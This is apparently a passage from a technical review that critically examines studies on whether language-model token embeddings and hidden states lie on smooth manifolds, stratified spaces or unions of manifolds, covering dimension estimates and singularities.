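Robinson and colleagues conclude that a model's response to a prompt should be less stable if the prompt contains a rejected token than if it has the same meaning without one. They also suggest that irregular neighbourhoods may explain "glitch tokens", which make models respond strangely, and argue that longer context would not remove the problem. They did not test the prediction about responses, and an earlier version of the paper left it to future experiments.

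Abrupt changes in dimension among token embeddings need not make a language model's behaviour unstable. The 2024 study argues that they should, because the model applies continuous functions to its embeddings, but a continuous function can be stable on a singular set. For example, the cross formed by the two coordinate axes is not a manifold at its centre, yet between any two points on the cross, the function x + y changes by at most about 1.4 times the distance between them. Instability depends on how strongly the model amplifies differences between inputs, and the shape of the embedding table does not determine this.

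Researchers could test directly whether rejected tokens make responses less stable. They could replace one word in many prompts with either a rejected token or one that passed, matched for meaning and frequency, then compare how much the responses change. Matching for frequency matters because rare tokens receive less training, which could make responses unstable whether or not the tokens' neighbourhoods are singular.

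### Recovering the geometry from prompts

Robinson, Dey and Kushner give some evidence that the embedding table's geometry affects a model's output. They asked whether someone without access to the table could recover its structure by prompting the model. They gave Llemma each of its 32,016 tokens as a separate prompt and collected 30 tokens of response. At each position, they recorded the three highest probabilities, but not which tokens they belonged to. This gave each token in the vocabulary 90 new coordinates, based only on the model's output.

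They proved that this procedure preserves the topology of the token set, including its dimension but not its distances, for all but exceptional choices of model and measurement. The number of measurements must be more than twice the dimension of a smooth manifold containing all the tokens. They assumed that a 28-dimensional manifold would be enough, which requires more than 56 measurements, and they used 90. That assumption relies on the dimensions found at larger radii. If the manifold needs all 4,096 dimensions, as the estimates at smaller radii suggest, the theorem would require more than 8,192 measurements.

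Collecting the responses took 13 hours on a laptop. The dimensions estimated from the new coordinates were close to those at larger radii in the original table, typically around 10. The researchers also compared 100 tokens of unusually low dimension with 100 chosen at random. The low-dimensional group again had lower estimates, though with more scatter and a bias towards 10.

This suggests that the coarse arrangement of tokens influences the output. However, the researchers checked only dimension, and the knees in the original curves were no longer clearly visible in the new ones. The experiment therefore does not show that singularities carry over to the responses, or that tokens near them make responses unstable.

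### The same method on a game-playing agent

*Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (Curry, Lagasse and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a small transformer trained to play a video game in which the player collects two coins in a room while avoiding moving spotlights. Each "token" is an image of the game, and the vectors come from the model's first transformer block, so they are closer to hidden states than to entries in an embedding table. The researchers recorded 250 games, which gave about 4,500 images.

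Estimates of the dimension near each image, made from the range between 50 and 90 neighbours, formed four groups, from 6–8 to 14–21. Images with few spotlights tended to have low dimensions and crowded ones high dimensions, as expected, since each moving spotlight adds ways in which the picture can vary. The boundaries between the groups are less certain. For a true dimension of 9, even the maximum-likelihood estimator with 90 neighbours has a standard deviation of about 1, so the groups 6–8 and 9–10 could easily overlap. The estimates also depend on how the neighbours are chosen. Using all neighbours at distances between 40 and 60 gave estimates as high as 45.

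In two games that the researchers followed step by step, the dimension rose sharply around when the player collected a coin. It also rose when the player seemed to hesitate between a coin and an escape route. Two games are too few to tell whether these rises were due to the player's situation or to the number of spotlights on screen.

The growth curves of eight images, two from each group, are more relevant to the manifold hypothesis. In four of them, the slope fell and then rose again, which Curry and colleagues interpret as a low-dimensional "flare" attached to a higher-dimensional region. They identified these rises by inspecting the curves. Curvature, uneven density and edges could produce the rises here too. Uneven density is likely because consecutive images from one game are similar.

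Curry and colleagues propose a stratified space instead, a set built from manifold pieces of different dimensions. They prove that every growth curve made of straight segments with whole-number slopes and a flat end occurs exactly at a point in some stratified space. Stratified spaces can therefore account for rising slopes, but no curve of this kind could be evidence against the stratified hypothesis unless the hypothesis limits how many pieces the space may have and how they meet.

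## Unions of manifolds and spaces with singular points

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to the single-manifold model. The strictest requires the pieces of the data to be separate. Others allow the pieces to touch, cross or meet at a point, and stratified spaces are among the most permissive.

### Separate pieces of different dimensions

*Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) proposes that image datasets lie on connected manifolds that do not touch and may differ in dimension. A loop of wire and a balloon some distance apart have this structure, since the wire has dimension 1 and the balloon's surface has dimension 2. The difference in dimension is the new element, because separate pieces of the same dimension already count as one manifold. The twenty loops of COIL-20, for example, are a one-dimensional manifold in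 twenty pieces.

Dimension might vary between classes of data because, for example, there are probably more ways to vary a handwritten 8 than a 1. Brown and colleagues applied the maximum-likelihood estimator to each class of image in six datasets. The estimates differed widely between classes in every dataset except SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Estimates from random subsets of one class differed much less, so sampling error does not explain the result. Bias might explain it, because curvature and uneven density also affect the estimates.

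One experiment shows how large the bias can be. An image generator with 120 controls produced pictures of golden retrievers. Varying all the controls gave an estimated dimension of 22. Varying only one gave an estimate of 3, although the true dimension was at most 1. Combining the two sets of pictures gave an estimate of 5, which doesn't describe either set.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether the classes are separate. A generative network turns random numbers into images by a continuous map, so if its inputs are connected, its images are too. It therefore cannot produce two separate sets of images without also producing images in between. If the classes are separate, training one network per class should give more realistic images for the same amount of computation. The table shows a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images, where lower is better. As a control,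 they also trained one network for each of several random groups of images.

| Dataset | One network | One per class | One per random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.1 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 51.2 | 36.8 | 61.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.8 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 146.7 | 133.3 | 154.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 145.0 | 209.9 | 146.5 |

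Separate networks clearly helped on three datasets. The SVHN scores varied too much between runs to support a conclusion. Brown and colleagues attribute the poor CIFAR-100 result to having only 500 images per class. Sorting the CIFAR-100 images into ten clusters instead gave a score of 134.3, which was better than the single network's.

This is good evidence that classes are mostly separate, but it cannot rule out thin connections between them, because two large clouds joined by a narrow strip would also be easier to learn separately. Brown and colleagues accept that some classes, such as 1s and 7s, may belong to one connected piece. They also note that their hypothesis does not cover changes of dimension within a piece.

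### Pieces that touch

Tying the balloon to the wire forms one connected set whose dimension changes at the knot. Wang and Wang (2024) argue in *CW Complex Hypothesis for Image Data* that image data often have this structure, even within one class. A CW complex consists of pieces glued together so that the boundary of each piece is made of pieces of lower dimension. A sheet of paper, for example, has an interior of dimension 2, four edges of dimension 1 and four corners of dimension 0. Each piece may contain a share of the data.

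To illustrate this, Wang and Wang generated 50,000 small pictures of a rectangle and a disc. One random number set the size and position of the rectangle, and another set those of the disc, so the pictures vary in at most two ways. But when the disc covers the rectangle, changing the rectangle's number does not change the picture, so these pictures lie along a curve. The estimated local dimension was below 1.5 for 27% of the dataset.

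Neural networks can cause the same collapse. The ReLU operation that flattened parts of a circle onto the axes would also flatten parts of a filled disc, leaving a two-dimensional quarter-disc with extra data along its straight edges and at its corner. Wang and Wang prove that any ReLU network turns smoothly distributed inputs into data on a CW complex. They expect the same result for smooth activations such as GELU in typical cases, but have not proved it.

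To test real images, they measured how much local dimension estimates vary within a dataset. For each point, let m be the average log ratio in the maximum-likelihood estimator with k neighbours, so that the estimated dimension is 1/m. Their indicator is

Iₖ = (k − 1) × (variance of m) / (mean of m)².

On a d-dimensional manifold with smooth density, m is the average of k − 1 nearly independent quantities, each with mean 1/d and standard deviation 1/d. Therefore m has mean 1/d and variance 1/((k − 1)d²), so the indicator is about 1 for any dimension. If the dimension varies across the data, the indicator rises to about 1 + kc², where c is the standard deviation of 1/d divided by the mean of 1/d.

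For the rectangles and discs, I₁₀₀ was 17.25. By this formula, a mixture of 27% one-dimensional and 73% two-dimensional points would give about 13, so the change in dimension accounts for most of the excess. For the real images that Wang and Wang tested, from the same six datasets that Brown and colleagues used, I₁₀₀ was well above 1 in every class. Random points on smooth ellipsoids gave values near 1.

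The indicator is very sensitive, though. With k = 100, a 10% variation in 1/d doubles it, and noise, edges or uneven density could easily cause that. The neighbourhoods are also large, since 100 neighbours are a fifth of the 500 images in a CIFAR-100 class. The result shows that single classes don't look like evenly sampled smooth manifolds at this scale, but variation in dimension is only one possible reason.

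The dimension plausibly varies between photographs because they don't all have the same features that can change. One object may hide another, a portrait may or may not include a beard, and a distant school bus shrinks to a few yellow pixels. The dimension can also change gradually. When only the tip of the setting sun is visible, changing the sun's radius barely changes the picture, so whether the radius counts as a dimension depends on the scale. Wang and Wang question only whether the dimension is constant. They still assume that each piece is smooth and leave testing that assumption to future research.

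### Strata in language-model embeddings

*Unraveling the Localized Latents* (Li and Sarwate, 2025) proposes that language-model embeddings form a stratified space, in which different kinds of text occupy manifold pieces, or strata, of different dimensions. Li and Sarwate took 500 texts from each of six sources, including film reviews, tweets and news articles, and used the vectors from each model's last layer. They then trained seven dictionaries of 32 directions each. Each dictionary represents a vector as a combination of its directions, and the limit on how many it can combine varies between dictionaries, from 8 to 32. Another network set the weight given to each dictionary, and they divided the vectors into five strata.

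In each cell below, the first number is how many principal directions account for 75% of the stratum's variance, and the second is the average number of dictionary directions in use.

| Stratum | RoBERTa | Llama-3.2-1B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 / 20.7 | 2 / 18.4 | 4 / 21.0 |
| 1 | 11 / 20.2 | 16 / 18.6 | 9 / 17.0 |
| 2 | 10 / 19.7 | 4 / 11.7 | 3 / 21.3 |
| 3 | 13 / 20.5 | 16 / 19.1 | 12 / 20.4 |
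| 4 | 5 / 19.5 | 13 / 17.1 | 8 / 22.9 |

Li and Sarwate take the variation as support for their hypothesis, but neither number measures the dimension near a point. PCA counts directions across a whole stratum, so a smooth curved surface cut into five unequal parts could also give five different counts. The two measures also differ in how they order the strata. In the DeepSeek model, the stratum with the fewest principal directions used more dictionary directions than the stratum with the most principal directions.

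The researchers chose the number of strata in advance and did not test whether the strata touch. They found that texts from similar sources cluster together and that the clusters differ in spread, but separate manifolds would explain this just as well.

### Sparse combinations of concepts

The linear representation hypothesis is a theoretical reason to expect strata that touch. Under this hypothesis, a hidden state is a sum of a few concept directions from a large collection, each with a positive strength. "Paris" might combine directions for France, capital cities and art, but not baseball. Mackey and colleagues point out that such sums form a stratified space whose pieces do not join smoothly.

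Suppose three concepts have directions at right angles to each other, and each hidden state contains at most two of them. Because strengths cannot be negative, each pair of concepts gives a quarter of a plane. The three quarter-planes meet like the floor and two walls in the corner of a room. This surface has charts, so it is a C⁰ manifold, but it has a crease wherever one of the two strengths in a pair reaches zero.

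With four concepts, three quarter-planes meet along each concept's axis, like pages at the spine of a book. No chart can map the neighborhood of a point on that axis to an open piece of the plane, so the set is no longer a manifold of any smoothness order. With 1,000 concepts, there are 499,500 quarter-planes, and 999 meet along each axis.

Whether real data come near these joins depends on how the strengths vary. If the "France" strength fades gradually to zero across texts, hidden states will fill the region around the join, but if the concept is always either absent or strong, the pieces stay apart, as in the union of separate manifolds. Mackey and colleagues add that if the strengths of two concepts are strongly correlated, the flat piece between them may become a curved hoop instead.

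### Words with several senses

A join can also arise when one vector represents several meanings of a word. Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius (2020), in *Topology of Word Embeddings*, give the example of "mole", whose vector should be close to those of "birthmark" and "counterspy", although these two should be far apart. They imagine a smooth space of meanings in which each sense of a word has its own point. Giving each word a single vector glues the points for its senses together. If the space of meanings is a surface, the glued space near "mole" looks like several sheets touching at one point.

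Neighbour counts would not reveal the problem, just as at the crossing of two lines, so neither a distance-based dimension estimate nor the volume-growth test would detect it.

Jakubowski and colleagues instead removed the word and examined the points around it. Removing one point from a sheet leaves it in one piece, but removing the only point where two sheets touch separates them. To measure this, they took the word's 50 nearest neighbours and kept only their directions from the word. They then joined the directions into larger and larger groups, closest first, and based a score on the sum of the distances at which groups merged.

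They tested the score on vectors from fastText, a method that gives each word one fixed vector. Among 100 words whose senses people had identified, the score's correlation with the number of senses was 0.42. Among 62,049 words in WordNet, a database of word meanings, it was only 0.09. The researchers expected a weaker result there because their training text was limited and WordNet makes very fine distinctions. Common words tend to have more senses, but word frequency does not explain the results because the score had almost no correlation with it.

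However, a high score may mean only that the neighbours vary in many directions, because the score sums merge distances and does not directly count separate groups. If 50 directions form two tight bundles pointing opposite ways, only one merge happens at a long distance, and the sum is little more than 2. If all 50 are at right angles to one another, there are no bundles, but each of the 49 merges happens at a distance of about 1.41, and the sum is about 69.

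Jakubowski and colleagues expect the effect to be weaker in models that use context, because these models give different senses of "mole" different vectors. Their argument therefore applies more to embedding tables than to hidden states.

### What each description does to the local claim

A union of separate manifolds still satisfies the local hypothesis. Any neighbourhood smaller than the gap between the pieces contains points from only one of them, and the hypothesis allows the pieces to have different dimensions. In practice, the gap has to be larger than the neighbourhoods researchers use.

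The hypothesis fails at a crossing, cusp or junction, such as the one between the room and the corridor, however small the radius. Nearby points still have regular neighbourhoods, but these shrink closer to the singular point, so no single radius works for the whole dataset.

Data on two crossing lines can satisfy the hypothesis even at the crossing, because both lines lie in a plane, which is a smooth manifold of low dimension. To close this loophole, the hypothesis must require the data near a point to spread over the whole of the approximating manifold there. Otherwise, the tangent space can include directions in which no data vary, such as the diagonals between the arms of an X. The manifold may also need many more dimensions than the pieces have. For example, a 10-dimensional piece and a 50-dimensional piece that cross at a single point may need a 60-dimensional manifold.

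The claim can also be kept by allowing a union of a few manifolds in each neighbourhood, as Bernas and colleagues do, but this gives up the single tangent space on which their calculations rely. Near a crossing, a point's displacement from one piece's tangent space shrinks only in proportion to its distance from the crossing, not to the square of that distance. If a second line crosses the first at 30 degrees, a point on it at distance t from the crossing is displaced by t/2 from the first line. At t = 0.1, the displacement is 0.05, a hundred times what it would be on a circle of radius 10. The expansion still works on each piece separately, but near the crossing it is hardest to tell which piece a point belongs to.

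### How much rare singular points matter

Singular points might be too rare to matter. Martinez and colleagues assume that pieces cross at an angle and that each crossing has a lower dimension than the pieces, so a random data point has zero probability of falling exactly on a crossing.

Points near a crossing can still be common. If another sheet crosses a square sheet of side 1 along its midline, 20% of the square lies within 0.1 of the crossing. If the two sheets touch only at the square's centre, about 3% does.

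In high dimensions, almost every neighbourhood may include part of a crossing. Suppose 50,000 points fill a 20-dimensional ball of radius 1, and another piece of the data crosses the ball along a slice that divides it in half. A neighbourhood of 50 points has a radius of about 0.71 at the centre of the ball and a larger one elsewhere, and more than 99.9% of the points are within 0.71 of the slice. Singular points could therefore affect most of the estimates even if they are rare.

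The zero-probability argument also assumes that no piece lies along the edge of another. This assumption fails in the disc and ReLU example, where three quarters of the data end up on the edges and corner of the remaining quarter.

### Methods for data in several pieces

*Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (Medina, Ness and colleagues, 2018) presents an early test for data on several manifolds that may cross. The method applies PCA to neighbourhoods of many sizes around each point and keeps the lowest dimension it finds. It then groups the points by dimension, fits flat pieces to each group, and measures how far other points in the dataset are from those pieces.

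They tested the method on a sphere, which has dimension 2, with a straight line, which has dimension 1, sticking out on both sides. The method assigned the correct dimension to only 157 of the 193 points on the line. It assigned dimension 3 to 37 points, most of them on the line near the sphere, where a neighbourhood includes two directions along the sphere and one along the line. Neighbours from other pieces similarly disturbed the tangent estimates in Mackey and colleagues' small network. On a laser scan of the Golden Gate Bridge, the method assigned dimension 1 to the cables, 2 to the surface of the bridge, and 3 to the places where the main cables meet the towers.

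An estimate higher than those of the surrounding pieces can therefore help locate a junction. But both datasets were densely sampled in only three dimensions, and Medina and colleagues left open whether the method would work on word vectors. A rejection applies only to the flat pieces that the method fitted, not to every possible union of manifolds.

A simpler approach is to keep dividing the data until each part looks like a single patch. *Manifold Bandits* applies this to a language model's embeddings of training problems. The method stops dividing a region when its TwoNN dimension estimate is low and links between near neighbours connect all its points. This is useful for grouping similar problems but does not test for singularities, because two crossing lines would meet both conditions.

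Martinez and colleagues prove guarantees for generative models of stratified data. They assume that the data lie on a fixed number of smooth manifolds without edges, with or without Gaussian noise, and that each manifold holds at least a minimum share of the data. Where the manifolds cross, the reach of their union is zero, so standard results do not apply. For a mixture of generative networks, they remove a narrow region around each crossing in the proof. The rest has positive reach, and the removed region adds an error proportional to its width.

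The proof works because it measures error by the average distance one would have to move the generated data to match the real data. A wrong shape within a small region has little effect on this average. The guarantee therefore covers the distribution as a whole, but not the tangent directions near a crossing.

Their second approach, which can also estimate dimension, uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. When a little noise moves a point off a manifold, the network's correction points back towards the manifold, roughly at right angles to it. Around a line in three-dimensional space, the corrections span two directions, so the estimated dimension is 3 − 2 = 1. Martinez and colleagues prove that, at any fixed distance from the singular points, the probability of a correct estimate approaches 1 as the sample grows, provided the network learns the corrections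 accurately enough.

Near a crossing, the piece with the lowest dimension determines the correction as the noise shrinks, because its data are concentrated in less volume. With a finite amount of noise, more than one piece influences the correction, and the estimated dimension may match none of them. The method therefore ignores any dimension that too few points share.

The experiments tested the method on a circle and a sphere that cross at two points in a space with 50 coordinates. Without noise, local PCA and the maximum-likelihood estimator were right for a large share of the points, but their accuracy quickly fell to zero with added noise. The diffusion method was more robust. However, the experiments used the largest ratio between the strengths of successive directions, whereas the proof concerns the largest difference.

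Mixed dimensions can also bias what diffusion models generate. Wang and Wang trained a diffusion model on equal numbers of images from a high-dimensional set and a low-dimensional set contained within it. A classifier assigned 55.8% of the generated images to the low-dimensional set. They suggest the same bias helps explain why image generators draw hands badly, since hands can vary in many ways but are often partly hidden.

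The assumptions of Martinez and colleagues would be hard to satisfy in a language model. If hidden states combine 1,000 concepts two at a time, the piece for each pair holds on average only 0.0002% of the data. These pieces also meet at their edges, where a concept's strength reaches zero, but their theory requires manifolds without edges.

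## Whether local structure is shared across contexts and models

A smooth neighbourhood may be specific to one context, one point or one model, and each possibility requires separate evidence. A word may have different neighbours when its context changes. The tangent directions at one point may not describe how the data vary at another. Two models may arrange the same words differently at small distances, even if their overall arrangements agree.

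### From one embedding to a cloud of hidden states

Before the first layer, a token's vector contains no information about the surrounding text. Mabrok writes it as the token's embedding plus a vector for its position. A model with 1,024 positions therefore has at most 1,024 starting vectors for "bank". Each layer then adds an attention update, which depends on the vectors of other tokens, and a feed-forward update, which depends only on the token's own vector. After one layer, "bank" can have a different vector for every text that might precede it.

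Mabrok claims that this processing organises irregular token embeddings into a manifold of hidden states. The evidence is mainly dimension estimates, which do not show that a manifold exists. Mabrok's formal hypothesis also places the token embeddings on a smooth manifold, so it is unclear what irregularity the processing would remove.

Context can remove a singularity in principle. Suppose the token embeddings lie on the two axes of a plane, and attention adds the previous token's vector to the current one. A point on the horizontal axis plus a point on the vertical axis can give any point in the plane, so the hidden states fill the plane and the singularity at the crossing disappears.

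### Whether longer sequences stay singular

Robinson and colleagues instead make their argument about Tʷ, where T is the idealised set of token embeddings and Tʷ is the set of all sequences of w tokens, with each token embedded separately. In the example of the cross, a pair of tokens is a point with four coordinates. The set of all such pairs is still singular, although the sums of the pairs fill a plane.

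The argument rests on the lemma that if X and X × Y are manifolds, where Y is any topological space, then Y is also a manifold. If T is not a manifold, the lemma implies that no two consecutive sequence lengths can both give a manifold.

The lemma is false as stated. R. H. Bing constructed a counterexample, the dogbone space, by collapsing certain arcs in three-dimensional space to points. The dogbone space is not a manifold, but its product with a line is topologically the same as four-dimensional flat space. The proof wrongly treats the projection from X × Y to Y as a submersion, a smooth map whose derivative reaches every direction in its target. This assumes that Y is already a smooth manifold, which is what the proof is meant to establish.

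The lemma does hold if X and X × Y are smooth submanifolds of flat spaces. From any point (x, y) in the product, one can move in every tangent direction of X while keeping y fixed, so the projection onto X is a submersion. The implicit function theorem then implies that the points of the product above a single x, which form a copy of Y, are a smooth submanifold. This argument requires only one continuous derivative, so it covers the C³ manifolds that Bernas and colleagues assume.

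A stronger result holds in the smooth case. The directions of movement from a sequence are all the combinations of the directions at its tokens, so if the sequences have a tangent space, the tokens must have one too. The constant-rank theorem then makes T a smooth submanifold. So if T is not a smooth submanifold, neither is Tʷ, for any length w.

This still doesn't settle whether the inputs a model receives are singular, because Tʷ contains every possible sequence, including nonsense, and real texts are a small part of it. If the first token of a pair always came from the horizontal arm of the cross and the second from the vertical arm, the pairs would form a plane. The lemma also doesn't apply to the hidden state at one position, as the sums in the same example illustrate.

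### Whether singularities reach the output

Robinson and colleagues also give conditions under which the structure of Tʷ carries over to a model's response. Suppose that T lies inside a manifold of dimension d, that the representation space has ℓ coordinates, and that someone collects m tokens of response to a prompt of w tokens. Their second theorem requires

m > 2wd/ℓ and m ≤ w.

Under these conditions, a "generic" transformer embeds Tʷ in its output, so that the topology of the set of prompts survives.

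The factor of 2 arises because a smooth map of a d-dimensional manifold generally needs more than 2d coordinates before small changes can remove every self-crossing. For example, if a closed curve in a plane crosses itself, a small nudge may only move the crossing, but in three dimensions an arbitrarily small nudge separates the strands. The prompts lie in a manifold of dimension wd and the response provides mℓ numbers, so mℓ has to exceed 2wd. Since m can be at most w, this is possible only if d is less than half of ℓ.

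Robinson and colleagues check the conditions using the median dimension near a token. With dimensions estimated at smaller radii, GPT-2 would need 1,038 response tokens, more than its context window of 1,024, and Llemma would need 8,193, more than its window of 4,096. Mistral would need only 97. With dimensions estimated at larger radii, the requirements fall to 38, 23 and 13 tokens, so all three models meet the conditions.

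However, the manifold has to contain every token, so its dimension must be at least the highest dimension near any token, not the median. A quarter of Mistral's tokens have estimated dimensions of 220 or more at smaller radii. A dimension of 220 would still require only 441 response tokens, but Mistral would fail if the dimension near even one token were 2,048 or higher.

"Generic" means that the conclusion holds for all but exceptional transformers, and that an arbitrarily small change can make an exceptional one ordinary. Training selects one particular transformer for its predictions, and that transformer could be exceptional, or close to it. For example, a model that responded identically to two spellings of a word would be exceptional, because it would merge two different inputs. A tiny change to its weights might separate the responses, but by too little for anyone to notice, since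 the theorem sets no minimum separation.

The theorem also covers only some kinds of singularity. A topological embedding preserves crossings and changes of dimension, but it can straighten a corner or a cusp, since a V and a straight line have the same topology. If a token fails the volume-growth test because of a tight bend or uneven density, the theorem does not imply that any irregularity reaches the output. The count of mℓ numbers is also based on a full vector for each response token, but a user who reads only the words receives far less information.

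### How a word's neighbourhood changes with context

In *Local Topology Measures of Contextual Language Model Latent Spaces*, Ruppik, Heck and colleagues (2024) measured neighbourhoods of hidden states. They ran task-oriented dialogues through RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, and stored every token's vector at the second-to-last layer. Around each vector, they took a neighbourhood of 128 points, including the vector itself. For example, the neighbourhood of "cheap" in a request for a cheap dinner contains other uses of "cheap", synonyms such as "inexpensive", and related words such as "restaurant".

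One study used persistent homology to describe the shape of each neighbourhood. This method joins points within a certain distance of one another, gradually increases that distance, and records when features such as loops appear and disappear. The same word can have different descriptions in different contexts. For example, "the" has one description inside the name "Autry Museum of the American West" and another as an ordinary article.

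Adding these descriptions to the word vectors helped a second network find important terms in a different set of dialogues, so the descriptions contain useful information about how a word is being used. It is less clear how much of this information is about shape rather than how far apart the neighbours are. The one-number summaries of the loops correlated strongly with the distance to far neighbours. Some correlation is unavoidable, because doubling all the distances in a neighbourhood also doubles the range of distances over which each loop lasts.

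Ruppik and colleagues also found only weak correlations between these summaries and perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. They conclude that the neighbourhoods contain information missing from the model's predictions. But perplexity reduces each prediction to a single number, so the full set of predicted probabilities could still contain that information. They also caution that the choice of dialogues may strongly affect the measurements, since it determines which vectors can be neighbours.

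*Less is More* (2025), a study of local dimension in contextual models, builds a set of vectors for each layer and distinguishes ordinary vectors from those computed with the token masked. The model has to infer a masked token from the surrounding text, so comparing the two neighbourhoods can isolate what context contributes.

If context shifted every word's hidden state by the same vector, it would move each neighbourhood without changing its shape. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, tested how far this is true for about 1,000 words. They measured each word's displacement, which is the difference between its hidden state in a neutral prompt and its state in a prompt about the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations or general knowledge.

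Hu and colleagues found that the leading principal direction explained only 7% to 15% of the variance in the displacements across all the models and layers they examined, and they conclude that context moves each word in its own way. But PCA measures variation around the average displacement, so these percentages leave out any shift that all the words share. Their other measurements suggest that this shared shift is large. The mean squared angle between a word's displacement and the average direction was 0.43 to 0.75 square radians, or roughly 38 to 50 degrees for a typical word, compared with about 90 degrees for unrelated directions.

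This fits the finding of Gupta and colleagues that context mostly shifted the seven weekdays together. The remaining differences between words were related to their meanings. In the four models for which Hu and colleagues report correlations, words with many close relatives in meaning tended to move less (rank correlations of −0.22 to −0.32), and concrete words tended to stay closer to the average direction (−0.21 to −0.41). The correlations are modest, but they suggest that context distorts some neighbourhoods more than others.

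### Whether directions found at one point work at another

A shared shift concerns whole neighbourhoods, but Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, asked whether the directions of variation inside neighbourhoods also recur. They built 1,400 groups of sentences covering 274 topics. Each group has one original sentence, about 24 paraphrases and about 21 edits that change the meaning, for example by changing an entity, a quantity, a time or whether the statement is negated.

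For each of seven language models, the method learned a single set of 256 directions for all groups. It could combine at most 32 of them to describe an edit. Training rewarded directions that reproduced the changes in hidden state caused by edits and ignored those caused by paraphrases. A second version could strengthen or weaken each direction depending on the original sentence, but could not rotate it. A third version could also change the directions themselves. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the real and reconstructed changes, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. The last column gives the result for the better of two ways of changing the directions.

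| Model | Shared directions | Shared directions, strengths adjusted | Directions adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.703 | 0.714 | 0.261 |
| Llama | 0.670 | 0.679 | 0.328 |
| Gemma | 0.686 | 0.701 | 0.344 |
| Qwen | 0.720 | 0.733 | 0.328 |
| GLM | 0.683 | 0.692 | 0.331 |
| DeepSeek | 0.712 | 0.721 | 0.346 |
| Falcon | 0.625 | 0.633 | 0.325 |

When Ahtesham and Zhong trained the first two versions on 1,116 groups and tested them on the other 284, the cosine similarity was 95% to 98% of its value on familiar groups. The directions transfer well to new sentences, but they describe the edits only moderately well, since a cosine of 0.70 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Transfer doesn't depend on the special training. On a separate set of 210 edits and paraphrases, ordinary principal directions reached 0.574 in Qwen and 0.528 in Mistral, compared with 0.562 and 0.530 for the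 shared directions.

The directions also affect the models' predictions. Removing an edit's active directions from the hidden state moved the predictions towards those for the original sentence, while removing equally strong inactive directions had almost no effect. But the individual directions are not unique. When training runs began with the same directions but used different random seeds, the directions matched between runs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.66 to 0.77.

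Ahtesham and Zhong reject the poor results in the last column as evidence that the true directions do not rotate, and the design of the comparison supports their caution. One of the flexible versions could have reproduced the shared directions exactly by setting its adjustments to zero, but in Mistral it did worse on new examples, both at reconstructing edits and at ignoring paraphrases. Its failure therefore reflects poor training or overfitting and is weak evidence about the geometry.

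Sharing 256 directions is also much weaker than sharing a tangent space. The tangent to a circle turns through every angle in the plane, yet two fixed directions are enough to describe it everywhere. Similarly, a 20-dimensional tangent space could turn a great deal within the span of 256 directions. The edits are also finite jumps between sentences, so they may not follow the tangent directions at the original sentence.

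Shafran and colleagues took the opposite approach and gave each region its own ten directions. These local directions helped locate only some kinds of information. When they tried to locate where Gemma-2-2B stores its choice of answer to multiple-choice questions, their method scored 80% with the directions and 39% with the region centres alone. For the continent, country or language associated with a place, the centres alone did as well as the full method.

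Measuring the overlap between the directions in different regions would test transfer more directly. If tangent directions carried over from one region to another, the directions in one would capture close to 100% of the variance spread evenly over the directions in the other. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, ten random directions capture on average only 0.24% of the variance spread evenly over another ten. Shafran and colleagues checked 670 regions and found that 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, but regions with related themes need not have similar directions.

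### Whether regions group the same things in different models

The regions differ between models. Shafran and colleagues had a language model label a sample of regions based on their contents. In Gemma-2-2B, most regions became narrow as their number grew, centring on a particular token or a very specific context. In Llama-3.1-8B, most regions remained broad and covered a topic, even when there were 32,000 of them.

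A hidden state's neighbours are therefore more likely to be other uses of the same word in Gemma, and different words on the same subject in Llama. Osman and colleagues showed, by varying the number of uses per word, that the mix of neighbours affects what a local dimension estimate measures. Shafran and colleagues suggest that differences in normalisation and attention may partly explain the contrast between the models. The two models also differ in size, vocabulary and training data, so the comparison cannot identify the cause.

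Llemma and Mistral are easier to compare because they have the same vocabulary. The volume-growth test rejected 33 tokens in Llemma and 40 in Mistral, and no legible token is on both lists. The Llemma list includes "clojure", "Leopold" and "Heaven", and the Mistral list includes "ember", "poured" and "monitor". Robinson and colleagues conclude that training affects each model's token space in a distinctive way. They also predict that the two models will respond quite differently to the same prompt if it contains irregular tokens.

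The lack of overlap is weak evidence for this. Two random lists of these lengths would share 0.04 tokens on average, so we would expect no overlap if most entries were false alarms. If the p-values are uncorrected, as they appear to be, chance could account for all but about 1 of the rejections in Llemma and 8 in Mistral. Even if both models had the same truly irregular tokens, the lists might share only one or two.

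The dimension estimates are better evidence because they cover the whole vocabulary. At smaller radii, the lower and upper quartiles of the estimates are both 4,096 in Llemma, and 9 and 220 in Mistral. At larger radii, they are 8 and 14 in Llemma, and 5 and 9 in Mistral. The two models' estimates therefore look far more alike at larger distances from individual tokens than close to them, although the radii may not be comparable between models.

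### Local similarity within model families

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) compares the global and local geometry of embeddings in three model families, GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Models in one family differ in size but use the same tokens. To compare global geometry, the researchers computed the cosine similarity of every pair among 20,000 tokens in each model, then correlated the results between models. Most correlations were high. The exceptions were Gemma 2 and the input embeddings of the larger Llama 3 models. These Llama models use separate vectors to predict tokens, and those vectors matched well.

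To compare local geometry, Lee and colleagues approximated each token's embedding as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, with weights adding up to 1. They compared the weights for the same token in two models. Most tokens had very similar weights, but some had a similarity of zero. Lee and colleagues attribute this to those tokens being missing from the training data. The vectors of such tokens are probably close to their random starting values, so there is no reason to expect their neighbours to match.

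This local measurement mostly concerns which tokens are neighbours. If all ten weights were equal, the similarity score would be the share of neighbours the two models have in common, so seven shared neighbours out of ten would give 0.7. Two models could have all the same neighbours and still differ in whether those neighbours lie near a smooth surface.

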